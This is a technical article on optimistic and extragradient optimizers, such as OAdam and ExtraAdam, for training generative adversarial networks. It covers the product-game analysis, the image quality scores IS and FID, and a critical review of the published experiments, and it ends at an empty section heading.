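# Optimistic and extragradient optimizers in deep adversarial training: the empirical record

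## Training two networks against each other, and how the result is scored

Optimistic and extragradient optimizers are variants of gradient descent for games, training problems in which two neural networks have conflicting objectives and each network's loss depends on the other's current weights. Ordinary gradient descent suits a single network with a fixed objective, but with two networks it can circle a solution without ever reaching it. From 2017 on, researchers proposed optimizers to prevent this circling and tested them mostly on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading way to produce synthetic images.

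### The GAN game and its losses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks at once. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), for instance an image. The discriminator D takes a sample and returns the probability that it is real data. Both networks train on one quantity,

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

with the first average over real samples x and the second over noise. Discriminator updates raise V and generator updates lower it. Since one network's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the reason for treating this as a game and not as an optimization problem: each network's cost depends on weights that only the other network controls.

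If both networks have unlimited capacity, the game can be solved exactly. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated samples. Substituting this into V gives the generator's objective, which is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. At the solution, the generator therefore reproduces the data distribution and D returns 1/2 everywhere. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither network can improve its loss by changing alone. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) points out that such an equilibrium may not exist with the non-convex losses of real GANs.

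The zero-sum loss also gives the generator little to learn from early in training, when the discriminator assigns generated samples probabilities near zero and log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat. If D gives a fake a probability of 0.001, the slope of the generator's loss with respect to the discriminator's raw output (before it becomes a probability) is only about 0.001 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the same slope 0.999. This non-saturating loss keeps the same stationary points, but the two losses no longer sum to zero, and much of the theory behind game optimizers assumes a zero-sum game.

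*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed how the difference between real and generated data is measured. If real data lie on a vertical line and generated data on a parallel line at distance θ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than zero, so its slope is zero and can't be used to move the lines closer. The earth-mover (or Wasserstein) distance, the least work needed to carry one distribution onto the other, is |θ|, and its slope gives the right direction at every θ other than zero. To estimate this distance, a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unrestricted number and maximizes E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] among functions of limited slope. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by clipping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, though they called this method "clearly terrible".

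Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed why. Clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and in deep critics the gradients exploded or vanished unless the threshold was just right. Their replacement, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

10 · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²],

where x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. They then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures. At a middling quality threshold 189 of them succeeded with WGAN-GP and 42 with the standard GAN loss, though the authors caution that they designed the set to display a regime where their method works. The penalty appears only in the critic's loss, so strictly speaking WGAN-GP is not a zero-sum game either.

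### Adam and the order of the updates

Nearly all of these experiments use Adam, or a close relative, as the baseline. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ

vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The hats mean that the two averages have been divided by 1 − β1ᵗ and 1 − β2ᵗ, respectively, to correct for starting at zero. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Because the gradient's scale cancels in the ratio, the step size α roughly bounds how far any weight moves in one update. The momentum coefficient β1 sets how much past gradients count. At the default of 0.9, the average reaches back about ten steps, and at zero only the current gradient counts. The formula is also defined for negative values of β1, though Kingma and Ba do not allow them.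 The default for β2 is 0.999.

Adam owes much of its popularity to those defaults rather than to a convergence guarantee. The defaults perform well across very different problems, according to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026). *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) notes that the original convergence claim was mistaken. Even with a single player, there are sequences of one-dimensional losses on which Adam's average excess loss over the best fixed choice never shrinks to zero.

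GAN researchers soon moved away from Adam's default settings. Arjovsky and colleagues found that WGAN training sometimes became unstable when the critic used Adam with β1 above zero. As the loss blew up, the Adam step usually pointed against the current gradient, which they saw only during this instability. They attributed the problem to the critic's loss changing as the generator moves, which makes past gradients outdated. They switched to RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β1 = 0, and Gulrajani and colleagues made β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.9 the defaults for WGAN-GP. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, took nearly the opposite view of momentum. They chose Adam because averaging past gradients makes the generator less prone to mode collapse, in which it produces only a few kinds of sample. Both claims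 could be true, since they concern different networks and different failures.

The order of the updates also matters. In a simultaneous update, both networks compute gradients at the current pair of weights and then both move. In an alternating update, one network moves first and the other computes its gradient against the new weights. The update ratio is the number of discriminator updates for each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which requires the least computation. Both WGAN papers used five, since a better-trained critic gives the generator a more reliable gradient. Heusel and colleagues got a similar effect by giving the two networks separate learning rates, with one update each.

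### Rotation in the smallest game

The circling shows up in a game where one player picks a number θ to minimize the product θφ and the other picks a number φ to maximize it. The equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. Simple GANs reduce to this game. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a WGAN that has to learn the mean v of a normal distribution. Its generator shifts its noise by θ, and its critic is linear with weights w. The expected loss is w · (v − θ), which is the product game with v − θ in place of θ and w in place of φ.

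With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηφₜ and φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + ηθₜ.

Squaring and adding the two updated values cancels the cross terms, so each step multiplies θ² + φ², the squared distance from the equilibrium at the origin, by exactly 1 + η². Each step is at right angles to the line towards the equilibrium, so it turns the pair around the origin and moves it slightly outwards. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 per step and about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. One full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the squared distance by 87%. Halving the step size cuts the growth per turn to about 37% but requires about twice as many steps, and no positive step size eliminates the growth.

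When the steps alternate instead, φ moves second and uses θₜ₊₁. The quantity θ² + φ² − ηθφ then never changes, so the pair stays on a nearly circular ellipse. Starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0 with η = 0.1, the squared distance from the origin stays between about 0.95 and 1.05. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) write in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that gradient descent enters a stable orbit on this game, while Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it diverges. These results are compatible because the orbit occurs with alternating (or infinitely small) steps and the divergence with simultaneous ones.

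Weight averaging addresses the circling without changing training, by evaluating a running average of the weights instead of the last weights. This works when the orbits are bounded. Gidel and colleagues show that under alternating steps, the uniform average of all past points approaches the equilibrium, with its squared distance falling as 1/(η²t²) after t steps. Under simultaneous steps, the average diverges along with the weights. Deep learning usually uses an exponential moving average (EMA), which replaces the old average by β times itself plus (1 − β) times the new weights. With β = 0.999, an EMA of the alternating orbit above settles into a circle about one hundredth as wide, while the weights themselves keep circling. Daskalakis and colleagues dismissed averaging as "prohibitive" for neural networks, arguing that the theorems behind it need a convex-concave game and two deep networks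 do not form one. The lack of a guarantee leaves open how averaging performs in practice.

The product game is also close to a worst case, because nothing in it pulls either player towards the saddle point. Heusel and colleagues ran noisy gradient steps on (1 + x²)(100 − y²), where the curvature does pull both players towards it. The players also diverged in this game when both learning rates were 0.01, but they converged without a special optimizer when both were 0.001. Trained networks could resemble either game, and much of the dispute over these optimizers is about which one they resemble.

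### Two scores for generated images

A GAN's losses say little about its samples, so researchers compare GANs by scoring images. Salimans and colleagues first paid annotators to separate real pictures from generated ones and found that the results changed drastically once annotators received feedback on their mistakes. Their automatic alternative, the Inception score (IS), passes each image x through a classifier trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 categories, and computes

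IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]).

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's label distribution for one image, p(y) is the average of those distributions over all images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. It ranges from 1 to the number of categories. *BEGAN* (2017) reports a score of 11.24 for real images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photos. The best model of Gulrajani and colleagues reached 7.86 on CIFAR-10 without using labels.

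The IS partly reflects human judgment. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of their samples by IS, annotators' accuracy at telling real from fake fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. But the formula doesn't use real data, so a generator that memorized one perfect picture per category would get the maximum score. Salimans and colleagues report low scores for collapsed models, while *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) warns that a collapsed generator can keep a good score. Both can be true, because collapse lowers the IS when the generator produces only a few categories, but not necessarily when it loses variety within each category. Scores also aren't comparable across datasets. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports low values on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, because digits are rarely among the classifier's categories.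 Salimans and colleagues also caution that optimizing the score directly will produce adversarial examples, which are images that exploit the classifier's errors.

Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to bring real data back in. They take the classifier's internal features for real and for generated images, summarize each set by its mean m and covariance matrix C, and compute

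FID = ‖m − m_real‖² + Tr(C + C_real − 2(C C_real)^½),

which is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. Lower is better. When they corrupted face photos with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or unrelated ImageNet pictures, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the IS wavered, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. To give a sense of scale, their separate learning rates took the best FID of a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 from 29.3 to 24.8 in somewhat less training time. An optimizer that claims a gain of one or two points is therefore claiming less than a change of schedule can deliver.

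FID is zero for any two sets of images with the same feature means and covariances, even if the images differ. It is also zero for a generator that simply reproduces the training set used to compute the real statistics. Both scores are also noisy, because they are computed from a finite sample, usually 50,000 images, and change when training is repeated with another random seed. Heusel and colleagues therefore plot the spread over eight runs. The reported score also depends on the choice of checkpoint. In some of their runs FID began to rise again partway through training, and their tables give the best value reached. Reporting the best value is common and defensible, but it hides whether training ever settled, which is a problem when the question is whether an optimizer stops networks from circling.

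More fundamentally, neither score measures distance from an equilibrium, because neither uses the discriminator. In the toy WGAN above, an orbiting generator passes through θ = v twice per orbit. A snapshot taken then would get a perfect FID, even though the pair is as far from equilibrium as at any other point of the orbit. Exploitability, the amount a freshly trained opponent can gain against a fixed player, would be a better test because it is zero at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. A WGAN critic trained nearly to its optimum gives roughly the generator's half of this quantity, and Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic's estimate tracked visible sample quality well. They also warned that the estimate's scale depends on the critic's architecture, so it cannot readily be used to rank models with different critics.

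### Three readings of the experiments

The scores don't directly show whether rotation has gone, so the same improvement in FID can have several explanations. Daskalakis et al. and Gidel et al. argue that rotation holds GANs back and that extrapolation, which means taking the gradient at a predicted next point, removes it. Extragradient methods do this, and optimistic methods approximate it using the previous gradient. If this explanation is right, their optimizers should beat Adam when both get equal tuning and the same gradient budget (the total number of gradient evaluations).

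On a more skeptical reading, ordinary Adam is enough when it is set up well, with a low β1, a gradient penalty and a sensible update ratio or pair of learning rates. Gulrajani and colleagues and Heusel and colleagues obtained stable training without extrapolation. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a large comparison in which most GAN variants performed about equally after tuning and random restarts. That comparison was of models rather than optimizers, so it supports this reading only by analogy, but it suggests how misleading an untuned baseline can be.

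The gains may also come from averaging and slower corrections, which could smooth out the orbit or damp the noise from estimating gradients on small batches. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* partly fits this explanation, since it pairs an extragradient step with a method for reducing that noise. If the explanation is right, averaging the weights from ordinary Adam should recover much of the benefit. Gidel and colleagues use both averaging and extrapolation, so a good score for the two combined can't distinguish this explanation from their own. That requires comparisons that add one technique at a time.

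## How optimistic Adam, ExtraAdam and related optimizers compute a step

Optimizers that extrapolate differ in how they estimate the gradient at the predicted next point and how they combine it with Adam's running averages.

### Three rules without Adam

Put the weights of both networks into one vector ω, and let F(ω) be the vector of gradients, each network's own loss differentiated with respect to its own weights. The extragradient method then makes two moves per update:

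uₜ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ)

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(uₜ)

The extragradient method takes a trial step from ωₜ to uₜ, then returns to ωₜ and applies the gradient found at uₜ. Korpelevich published the method in 1976, and Gidel and colleagues trace the idea to Polyak's 1963 work on stabilizing prices by extrapolating them. Unlike extragradient, Nesterov's momentum continues from the look-ahead point, and it does not converge on the product game.

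Extragradient approximates an implicit step, ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ₊₁), which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. The implicit step converges on the product game at any step size, but each update requires solving an equation in all the weights. Extragradient avoids this by using the trial point uₜ as an estimate of ωₜ₊₁.

The guess costs a second gradient evaluation. Extrapolation from the past avoids this by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point:

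uₜ = ωₜ − ηF(uₜ₋₁)

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(uₜ)

Gidel and colleagues derived this rule from the extragradient method by changing only the first line, where F(uₜ₋₁) replaces F(ωₜ). They note that Chiang and colleagues proposed the same scheme for online optimization in 2012.

The optimistic update of Daskalakis and colleagues has no separate trial point:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − 2ηF(uₜ) + ηF(uₜ₋₁)

Optimistic gradient descent takes an ordinary step plus a correction of −η(F(uₜ) − F(uₜ₋₁)), which assumes that the gradient will change again by the same amount as it just did. A more general form allows any prediction M of the next gradient, with the step −η(gₜ + Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ), where gₜ is the current gradient. Predicting that the next gradient will equal the current one gives the rule above. A running average and a discounted average of past gradients have also been tried as predictions.

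Without constraints, the last two rules are the same. In extrapolation from the past, the next trial point is

uₜ₊₁ = ωₜ₊₁ − ηF(uₜ) = ωₜ − 2ηF(uₜ),

and the definition of uₜ gives ωₜ = uₜ + ηF(uₜ₋₁). Substituting this yields the optimistic update exactly. The optimistic sequence is therefore the sequence of trial points, and ωₜ never has to appear. The argument fails if training forces the weights back into an allowed range after every move, as weight clipping does in the original WGAN, because ωₜ can then no longer be recovered from the clipped trial point. It also fails once Adam rescales the gradients.

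The literature uses the same names for different algorithms. Daskalakis and colleagues use "optimistic mirror descent" for the one-gradient rule, while *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a generalization of the two-gradient extragradient method. The two papers' "optimistic Adam" algorithms differ in the same way. Here, optimistic Adam (OAdam) always means the one-gradient version.

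### The product game over 100 updates

On the game θφ, F(θ, φ) = (φ, −θ). An extragradient step first moves to the trial point (θ − ηφ, φ + ηθ). Applying the gradient found there to the original point gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)θₜ − ηφₜ and φₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)φₜ + ηθₜ.

When both are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, so each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901. For example, from the pair (1, 0), the trial point is (1, 0.1), where an ordinary step would end, and the full update ends at (0.99, 0.1). After 100 updates, which take 200 gradient evaluations, the squared distance is 0.9901¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its starting value. The same number of ordinary simultaneous steps would have increased it 2.7-fold. The implicit step's factor is 1/(1 + η²) = 0.990099, so at this step size using a guess shrinks the distance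 almost as much as the implicit step does.

The optimistic update depends on two earlier points, so its factor takes a little more work. Writing the pair as one complex number z = θ + iφ turns F into multiplication by −i, and the rule becomes

zₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2iη)zₜ − iηzₜ₋₁.

Trying zₜ = λᵗ gives λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0, with solutions

λ = ½(1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)).

The larger solution has squared size ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)), which is 0.98990 at η = 0.1. The smaller one has squared size 0.0101 and becomes negligible within a few updates. After 100 updates, which take only 100 gradient evaluations, the squared distance is therefore about 0.98990¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36 of its starting value. The exact figure is 0.362 at the points ωₜ of extrapolation from the past, and 0.370 along the optimistic sequence if its first step is an ordinary gradient step. The two methods are practically equal per update, so with 200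 evaluations the optimistic update reaches about 0.13.

With both methods, the pair still circles the equilibrium about once every 62 updates, but it now spirals inwards. The gain depends heavily on the step size, because each update shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of roughly η². At η = 0.05, 100 extragradient updates leave 78% of the squared distance. Extragradient converges on this game only for step sizes below 1, and the optimistic update only for those below about 0.58.

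Gidel and colleagues show that any game of the form θᵀAφ splits into separate product games, one for each singular value σ of the matrix A, and each behaves as if its step size were ση. With many weights, the slowest of these games limits overall convergence. If one has a singular value a tenth of that in the example above, its effective step size is 0.01, and 100 extragradient updates remove only about 1% of its squared distance from the equilibrium.

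### The Adam versions, line by line

OAdam applies the optimistic update to Adam's scaled steps. Each network carries out the following in every update:

1. Compute the gradient gₜ at the current weights θₜ₋₁.
2. Add gₜ to the averages m and v, as in Adam.
3. Apply Adam's start-up corrections and form the scaled step dₜ = m̂ₜ / √(v̂ₜ + ε).
4. Set θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − 2αdₜ + αdₜ₋₁, and keep dₜ for the next update.

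Only the last line differs from Adam, which would use −αdₜ.

ExtraAdam gives Adam an extragradient trial step. Its averages m and v carry over from one update to the next, and each update changes them twice:

1. Draw a mini-batch (a small random sample of the data) and compute the gradient gₜ at ωₜ.
2. Add gₜ to m and v.
3. Take the trial step uₜ = ωₜ − α m̂ / √(v̂ + ε).
4. Draw a new mini-batch and compute the gradient g′ₜ at uₜ.
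5. Add g′ₜ to the same m and v.
6. Return to ωₜ and set ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − α m̂ / √(v̂ + ε), with the averages from line 5.

PastExtraAdam replaces line 1 with the stored gradient g′ₜ₋₁ from the previous trial point and leaves the rest unchanged. Gidel and colleagues present both algorithms as practical proposals and do not prove that either converges.

PastExtraAdam and OAdam are different optimizers, although both need one gradient evaluation per update and their versions without Adam are identical. OAdam adds each gradient to its moving averages once and later subtracts the old scaled step unchanged. PastExtraAdam adds each gradient twice, first when it is new and again for the next trial step, and it rescales the old gradient with the updated second-moment average v.

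The size of this difference depends on the momentum coefficient. Suppose that the denominators stay constant and the start-up corrections have faded. The direction of an OAdam step is then proportional to

2mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = 2(1 − β1)gₜ + (2β1 − 1)mₜ₋₁.

At β1 = 0 this is 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, the pure optimistic update. At β1 = 0.5 it is gₜ, because the optimistic correction only cancels the momentum, so OAdam takes nearly the same steps as Adam with β1 = 0. The same calculation for PastExtraAdam's trial points at β1 = 0.5 gives 1.25 times the newest gradient minus 0.25 times the average of earlier ones, so some of the look-ahead remains.

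Daskalakis and colleagues and Gidel and colleagues both used β1 = 0.5 in their image experiments. At that setting, none of the Adam variants spirals inwards on the product game with simultaneous updates, constant denominators and a step size of 0.1. Over 100 updates, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows about 15-fold with Adam, 2.7-fold with OAdam and 1.4-fold with ExtraAdam or PastExtraAdam. For small steps, the players spiral inwards only when β1 is below about 0.33 for OAdam and about 0.41 for ExtraAdam and PastExtraAdam. These thresholds don't carry over directly to GAN training, where Adam's denominators change and the losses have curvature that can pull the players in. But they make it harder to attribute an improvement at β1 = 0.5 to the mechanism that works at β1 = 0.

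### Two further variants

Optimistic Adagrad, described by Liu, Mroueh and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets*, uses extrapolation from the past but scales the steps as Adagrad, an older optimizer, does. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. Adam's v gradually reduces the weight of old gradients, but this sum keeps them at full weight, so the effective step sizes can only fall. Adagrad also has no momentum average for the optimistic correction to cancel.

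In return, the method has a guarantee that OAdam and ExtraAdam lack. Liu and colleagues bound the number of updates needed to reduce the gradient's size to ε. The bound is of order ε⁻⁴ for the unscaled method and improves towards ε⁻² for Optimistic Adagrad when the accumulated gradients grow slowly. Both results assume that there is a solution that −F never points away from, whatever the weights are. The product game only just meets this condition, because −F is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. The condition remains an assumption for a pair of deep networks.

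The double-step-size extragradient method changes the length of the two moves. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, use a longer step γ for the trial and a shorter step η for the update, with noisy gradients in mind:

uₜ = ωₜ − γF(ωₜ)

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(uₜ)

On the product game, each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηγ)² + η². With both steps at 0.05, 78% of the squared distance remains after 100 updates. Lengthening only the trial step to 0.1 reduces this to 47% without extra computation.

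### What each update costs

In the table below, one gradient evaluation means one gradient for each network. Stored vectors are the weight-sized vectors an implementation must keep in memory besides the weights and the current gradient.

| Method | Gradient evaluations per update | Fresh mini-batches | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 2 | 1 |
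| Extragradient, reused mini-batch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Double-step-size extragradient | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Extrapolation from the past | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimistic update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OAdam | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ExtraAdam | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| PastExtraAdam | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Two-gradient Adam of Mertikopoulos and colleagues | 2 | not stated | 5 |
| Optimistic Adagrad | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these methods need only modest extra memory. The main overhead is the second gradient, since computing gradients takes up most of the training time. Extragradient and ExtraAdam compute two gradients per update, so they look twice as efficient when plotted against updates as when plotted against gradient evaluations.

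### Choices that pseudocode leaves open

Extragradient can compute its two gradients on the same mini-batch or on different ones. Gidel and colleagues use fresh mini-batches in their main algorithms and describe reusing one mini-batch in an appendix. They consider reuse because the two gradients then share the same sampling error, so the trial step can correct oscillations that this error causes. But the trial point then depends on the mini-batch, so the second gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true one.

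In the product game, the choice between reusing a mini-batch and drawing a fresh one can decide whether extragradient converges. Suppose the loss on a mini-batch is aθφ, where a is either 3 or −1 with equal probability, a deliberately strong noise around an average of 1. At η = 0.1, extragradient multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by an average of 0.954 per update with a reused mini-batch and 1.033 with fresh ones. The error bound that Gidel and colleagues give for reuse contains an additional term that doesn't vanish when the noise does. The two versions are identical without noise, so this term reflects a looser proof and doesn't show that fresh mini-batches are better. One-gradient methods don't have this choice, since their stored gradient always comes from an earlier mini-batch.

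A second choice is whether the averages used for the final step should include the gradient that produced the trial step, as they do in ExtraAdam. At β1 = 0.5, and again ignoring the start-up corrections, ExtraAdam's final step gives a weight of 0.5 to the gradient at the trial point, 0.25 to the gradient at the starting point and 0.25 to older gradients. Pure extragradient would use only the gradient at the trial point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues keep separate averages for the two steps and allow each step its own learning rate. They report that separate averages worked better in practice but don't give a comparison. They set β1 = 0 in their image experiments, so separate averages could affect only the denominators of the updates there.

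Sharing the averages also changes the effect of Adam's β1 and β2. ExtraAdam and PastExtraAdam update m and v twice per step, so at β1 = 0.5 only 25% of the old m remains after one step, compared with 50% in Adam. An experiment that uses the same β1 and β2 for Adam and either of these optimizers therefore compares averages that decay at different rates per step. The start-up corrections also have to count both updates, with exponents 2t − 1 and 2t in place of t.

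The position of ε also differs. Daskalakis et al. and Gidel et al. put it inside the square root in their pseudocode, while Kingma and Ba, like Mertikopoulos et al., add it outside. With the common value of 10⁻⁸, the denominator can't fall below 10⁻⁴ if ε is inside the root, or below 10⁻⁸ if it is outside. For weights with very small gradients, this difference changes the step far more than the optimistic correction would.

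The ratio of discriminator to generator updates affects how well the previous gradient predicts the next one. If the discriminator makes five updates for each generator update, the generator's stored gradient is five discriminator updates old. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that this destroys the benefit of optimism, and they recommend a ratio of one.

ExtraAdam produces both trial points and updated points, so the experimenter must choose which weights to evaluate. Gidel and colleagues allow either as the output, or an average of the trial points.

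## The case for extrapolation, from its proponents' experiments

Proponents of extrapolation argue that GAN researchers had been using the wrong kind of algorithm. Gidel and colleagues accept gradient descent for minimizing a single loss but deny that it is "a sound optimization algorithm" for a two-player game. They add that mini-batch noise doesn't cause the oscillation on simple games, so better gradient estimates would not stop it. Most work on unstable GANs at the time proposed new losses or architectures. Extrapolation requires neither and changes only a few lines of the optimizer, so in principle it can be added to any GAN.

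### Guarantees in simple games

Daskalakis and colleagues start from the theory of repeated games. In a convex-concave game, each player's loss is convex in that player's own weights. If both players run ordinary gradient descent in such a game, the theory guarantees only that the average of their weights approaches an equilibrium, with an error of order 1/√T after T steps. An optimistic player can do better because its opponent also moves in small steps, which makes the last gradient a good guess for the next one. When both players are optimistic, this error falls as 1/T. Constants aside, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes about 100 steps instead of 10,000.

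*Training GANs with Optimism* proves a theorem about the final weights, which are what GAN users normally keep. In any game of the form xᵀAy, optimistic updates with a small enough step size bring the players close to an equilibrium, and the bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the square root of the step size. The bound is conservative, since in the product game xy the players converge to the equilibrium itself.

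Gidel and colleagues also cover games in which curvature pulls the players towards the solution. Let μ be the strength of this pull and L the fastest rate at which the gradient vector F can change. With a step size of 1/(4L), extrapolation from the past multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/(4L) per update. Ordinary gradient steps also converge on such games, but slowly if the rotation is much stronger than the pull. For example, adding a weak quadratic pull to the product game can make μ one hundredth of L. Ordinary simultaneous steps at their best step size then multiply the squared distance by 1 − (μ/L)² = 0.9999 per update, so halving it takes about 6,900 updates, compared with at most about 280 for extrapolation from the past. The proponents' case can therefore hold for GANs that don't behave like the product game, as long as rotation is much stronger than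 the pull.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues go beyond convex-concave games with a condition they call coherence. A game is coherent if its saddle points are exactly the points that −F never points away from, wherever the players are. With exact gradients, the two-gradient method converges in every coherent game, and no step takes it further from the solution. Ordinary gradient descent fails to converge in some of these games, including the product game.

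When gradients are noisy, as they are in all GAN training, the convergence theorem for the two-gradient method requires strict coherence, meaning that −F always points at least partly towards the solution. The product game does not meet this condition. The paper also proves that ordinary gradient descent converges with noisy gradients in strictly coherent games, so these theorems give no reason to prefer extrapolation when there is noise.

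Gidel and colleagues give different error bounds for ordinary descent and extragradient under noise, though only for averaged weights in games that meet a condition similar to convexity. At a constant step size η, ordinary descent leaves an error of up to η(M² + σ²)/2, where M² bounds the squared size of the noisy gradient and σ² bounds its variance. Extragradient leaves an error of up to 3.5ησ², which is smaller when M² exceeds 6σ². Gidel and colleagues expect M to be much larger than σ in practice, but they also note that GANs built from neural networks don't satisfy the condition. The theory therefore makes extrapolation reasonable to try, but the case for using it depends on experiments.

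### A two-number generator

The first experiments used games small enough to plot. Daskalakis and colleagues trained a toy WGAN to learn the mean of a normal distribution, which was (3, 4). Gradient descent kept circling. Momentum, a gradient penalty and up to 15 critic updates per generator update all narrowed the circle, and the additional critic updates helped most, but none of them eliminated it. Optimistic updates converged, and they stayed stable with mini-batches of 50 and 200 samples. In a second toy problem, the generator learned a covariance matrix and the game was no longer a simple product. Optimistic updates converged again, and gradient descent did not.

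The test of the gradient penalty was less informative than it looks, because the penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1, while the slope at this game's equilibrium is 0. With the penalty added, no pair of weights is stationary for both players, so no optimizer could have converged. The failure doesn't apply to penalties that pull the slope towards 0.

### DNA sequences with a known answer

The DNA experiment of Daskalakis and colleagues avoids the main weakness of image scores because the true distribution is known. That distribution is a position-weight matrix, which gives the probability of each of the four nucleotides at each of six positions. It has only 18 free parameters and allows 4,096 sequences. The researchers drew 40,000 sequences from it, held out 10% for validation, and trained WGANs with small convolutional networks on the rest. They scored each generator by the KL divergence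 between its output and the true distribution, which needs no image classifier. They trained an unusually large number of models, 50 for each combination of optimizer and learning rate.

They first compared the models at the learning rate and iteration with the lowest critic loss on the held-out sequences. Optimistic gradient descent reached a lower KL divergence than the variants of ordinary gradient descent, which included momentum, Nesterov momentum and Adagrad. They also compared the models at the end of training, where optimistic Adam did best. This is the better test of the theory, since a generator and critic that are circling can still look good at a well-chosen iteration. However, the baselines listed for this task don't include ordinary Adam, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead came from optimism and how much from Adam's scaling.

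In both comparisons, optimistic gradient descent did better with one critic update per generator update than with five. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this because they thought extra critic updates would make the generator's next gradient harder to predict.

This argument doesn't follow from the product game, though. With alternating optimistic updates at η = 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 2% per generator update at a ratio of one and by about 6% at a ratio of five. The higher ratio requires three times as many gradients, so the two are about equally efficient. Five small steps in a constant direction are as predictable as one. If the argument holds for neural networks, it must depend on something the product game lacks, such as noise or gradients that change direction during the five updates.

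### Optimistic Adam on CIFAR-10

Daskalakis and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 images with Adam and optimistic Adam, each at update ratios of 1:1 and 5:1. Adam did poorly at 1:1 and better at 5:1. Optimistic Adam did better at 1:1, where it had the best Inception score of the four combinations. They then repeated the two best combinations, Adam at 5:1 and optimistic Adam at 1:1, in 35 runs of 30 epochs (passes through the training images) each, and optimistic Adam again did better.

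With 35 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the runs were short. Each lasted 30 epochs, or about 23,000 batches, given CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a batch size of 64. Gidel and colleagues trained their generators for 500,000 updates. In the initial comparison, optimistic Adam reached its best score at epoch 94, well beyond the length of the repeated runs. The experiment is good evidence that optimistic Adam makes faster early progress, which the authors also emphasize, but weaker evidence about final performance.

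Every optimizer used a learning rate of 0.0001, β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.9, with no separate tuning. The paper cites an appendix of Gulrajani and colleagues for these values and takes the penalty and batch size from the same source. Since optimistic Adam with β1 = 0.5 moves much like ordinary Adam with β1 = 0, the improvement could come from removing momentum. Running ordinary Adam at 1:1 with β1 = 0 would have tested this, but it was not one of the four combinations.

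### Five optimizers, three networks

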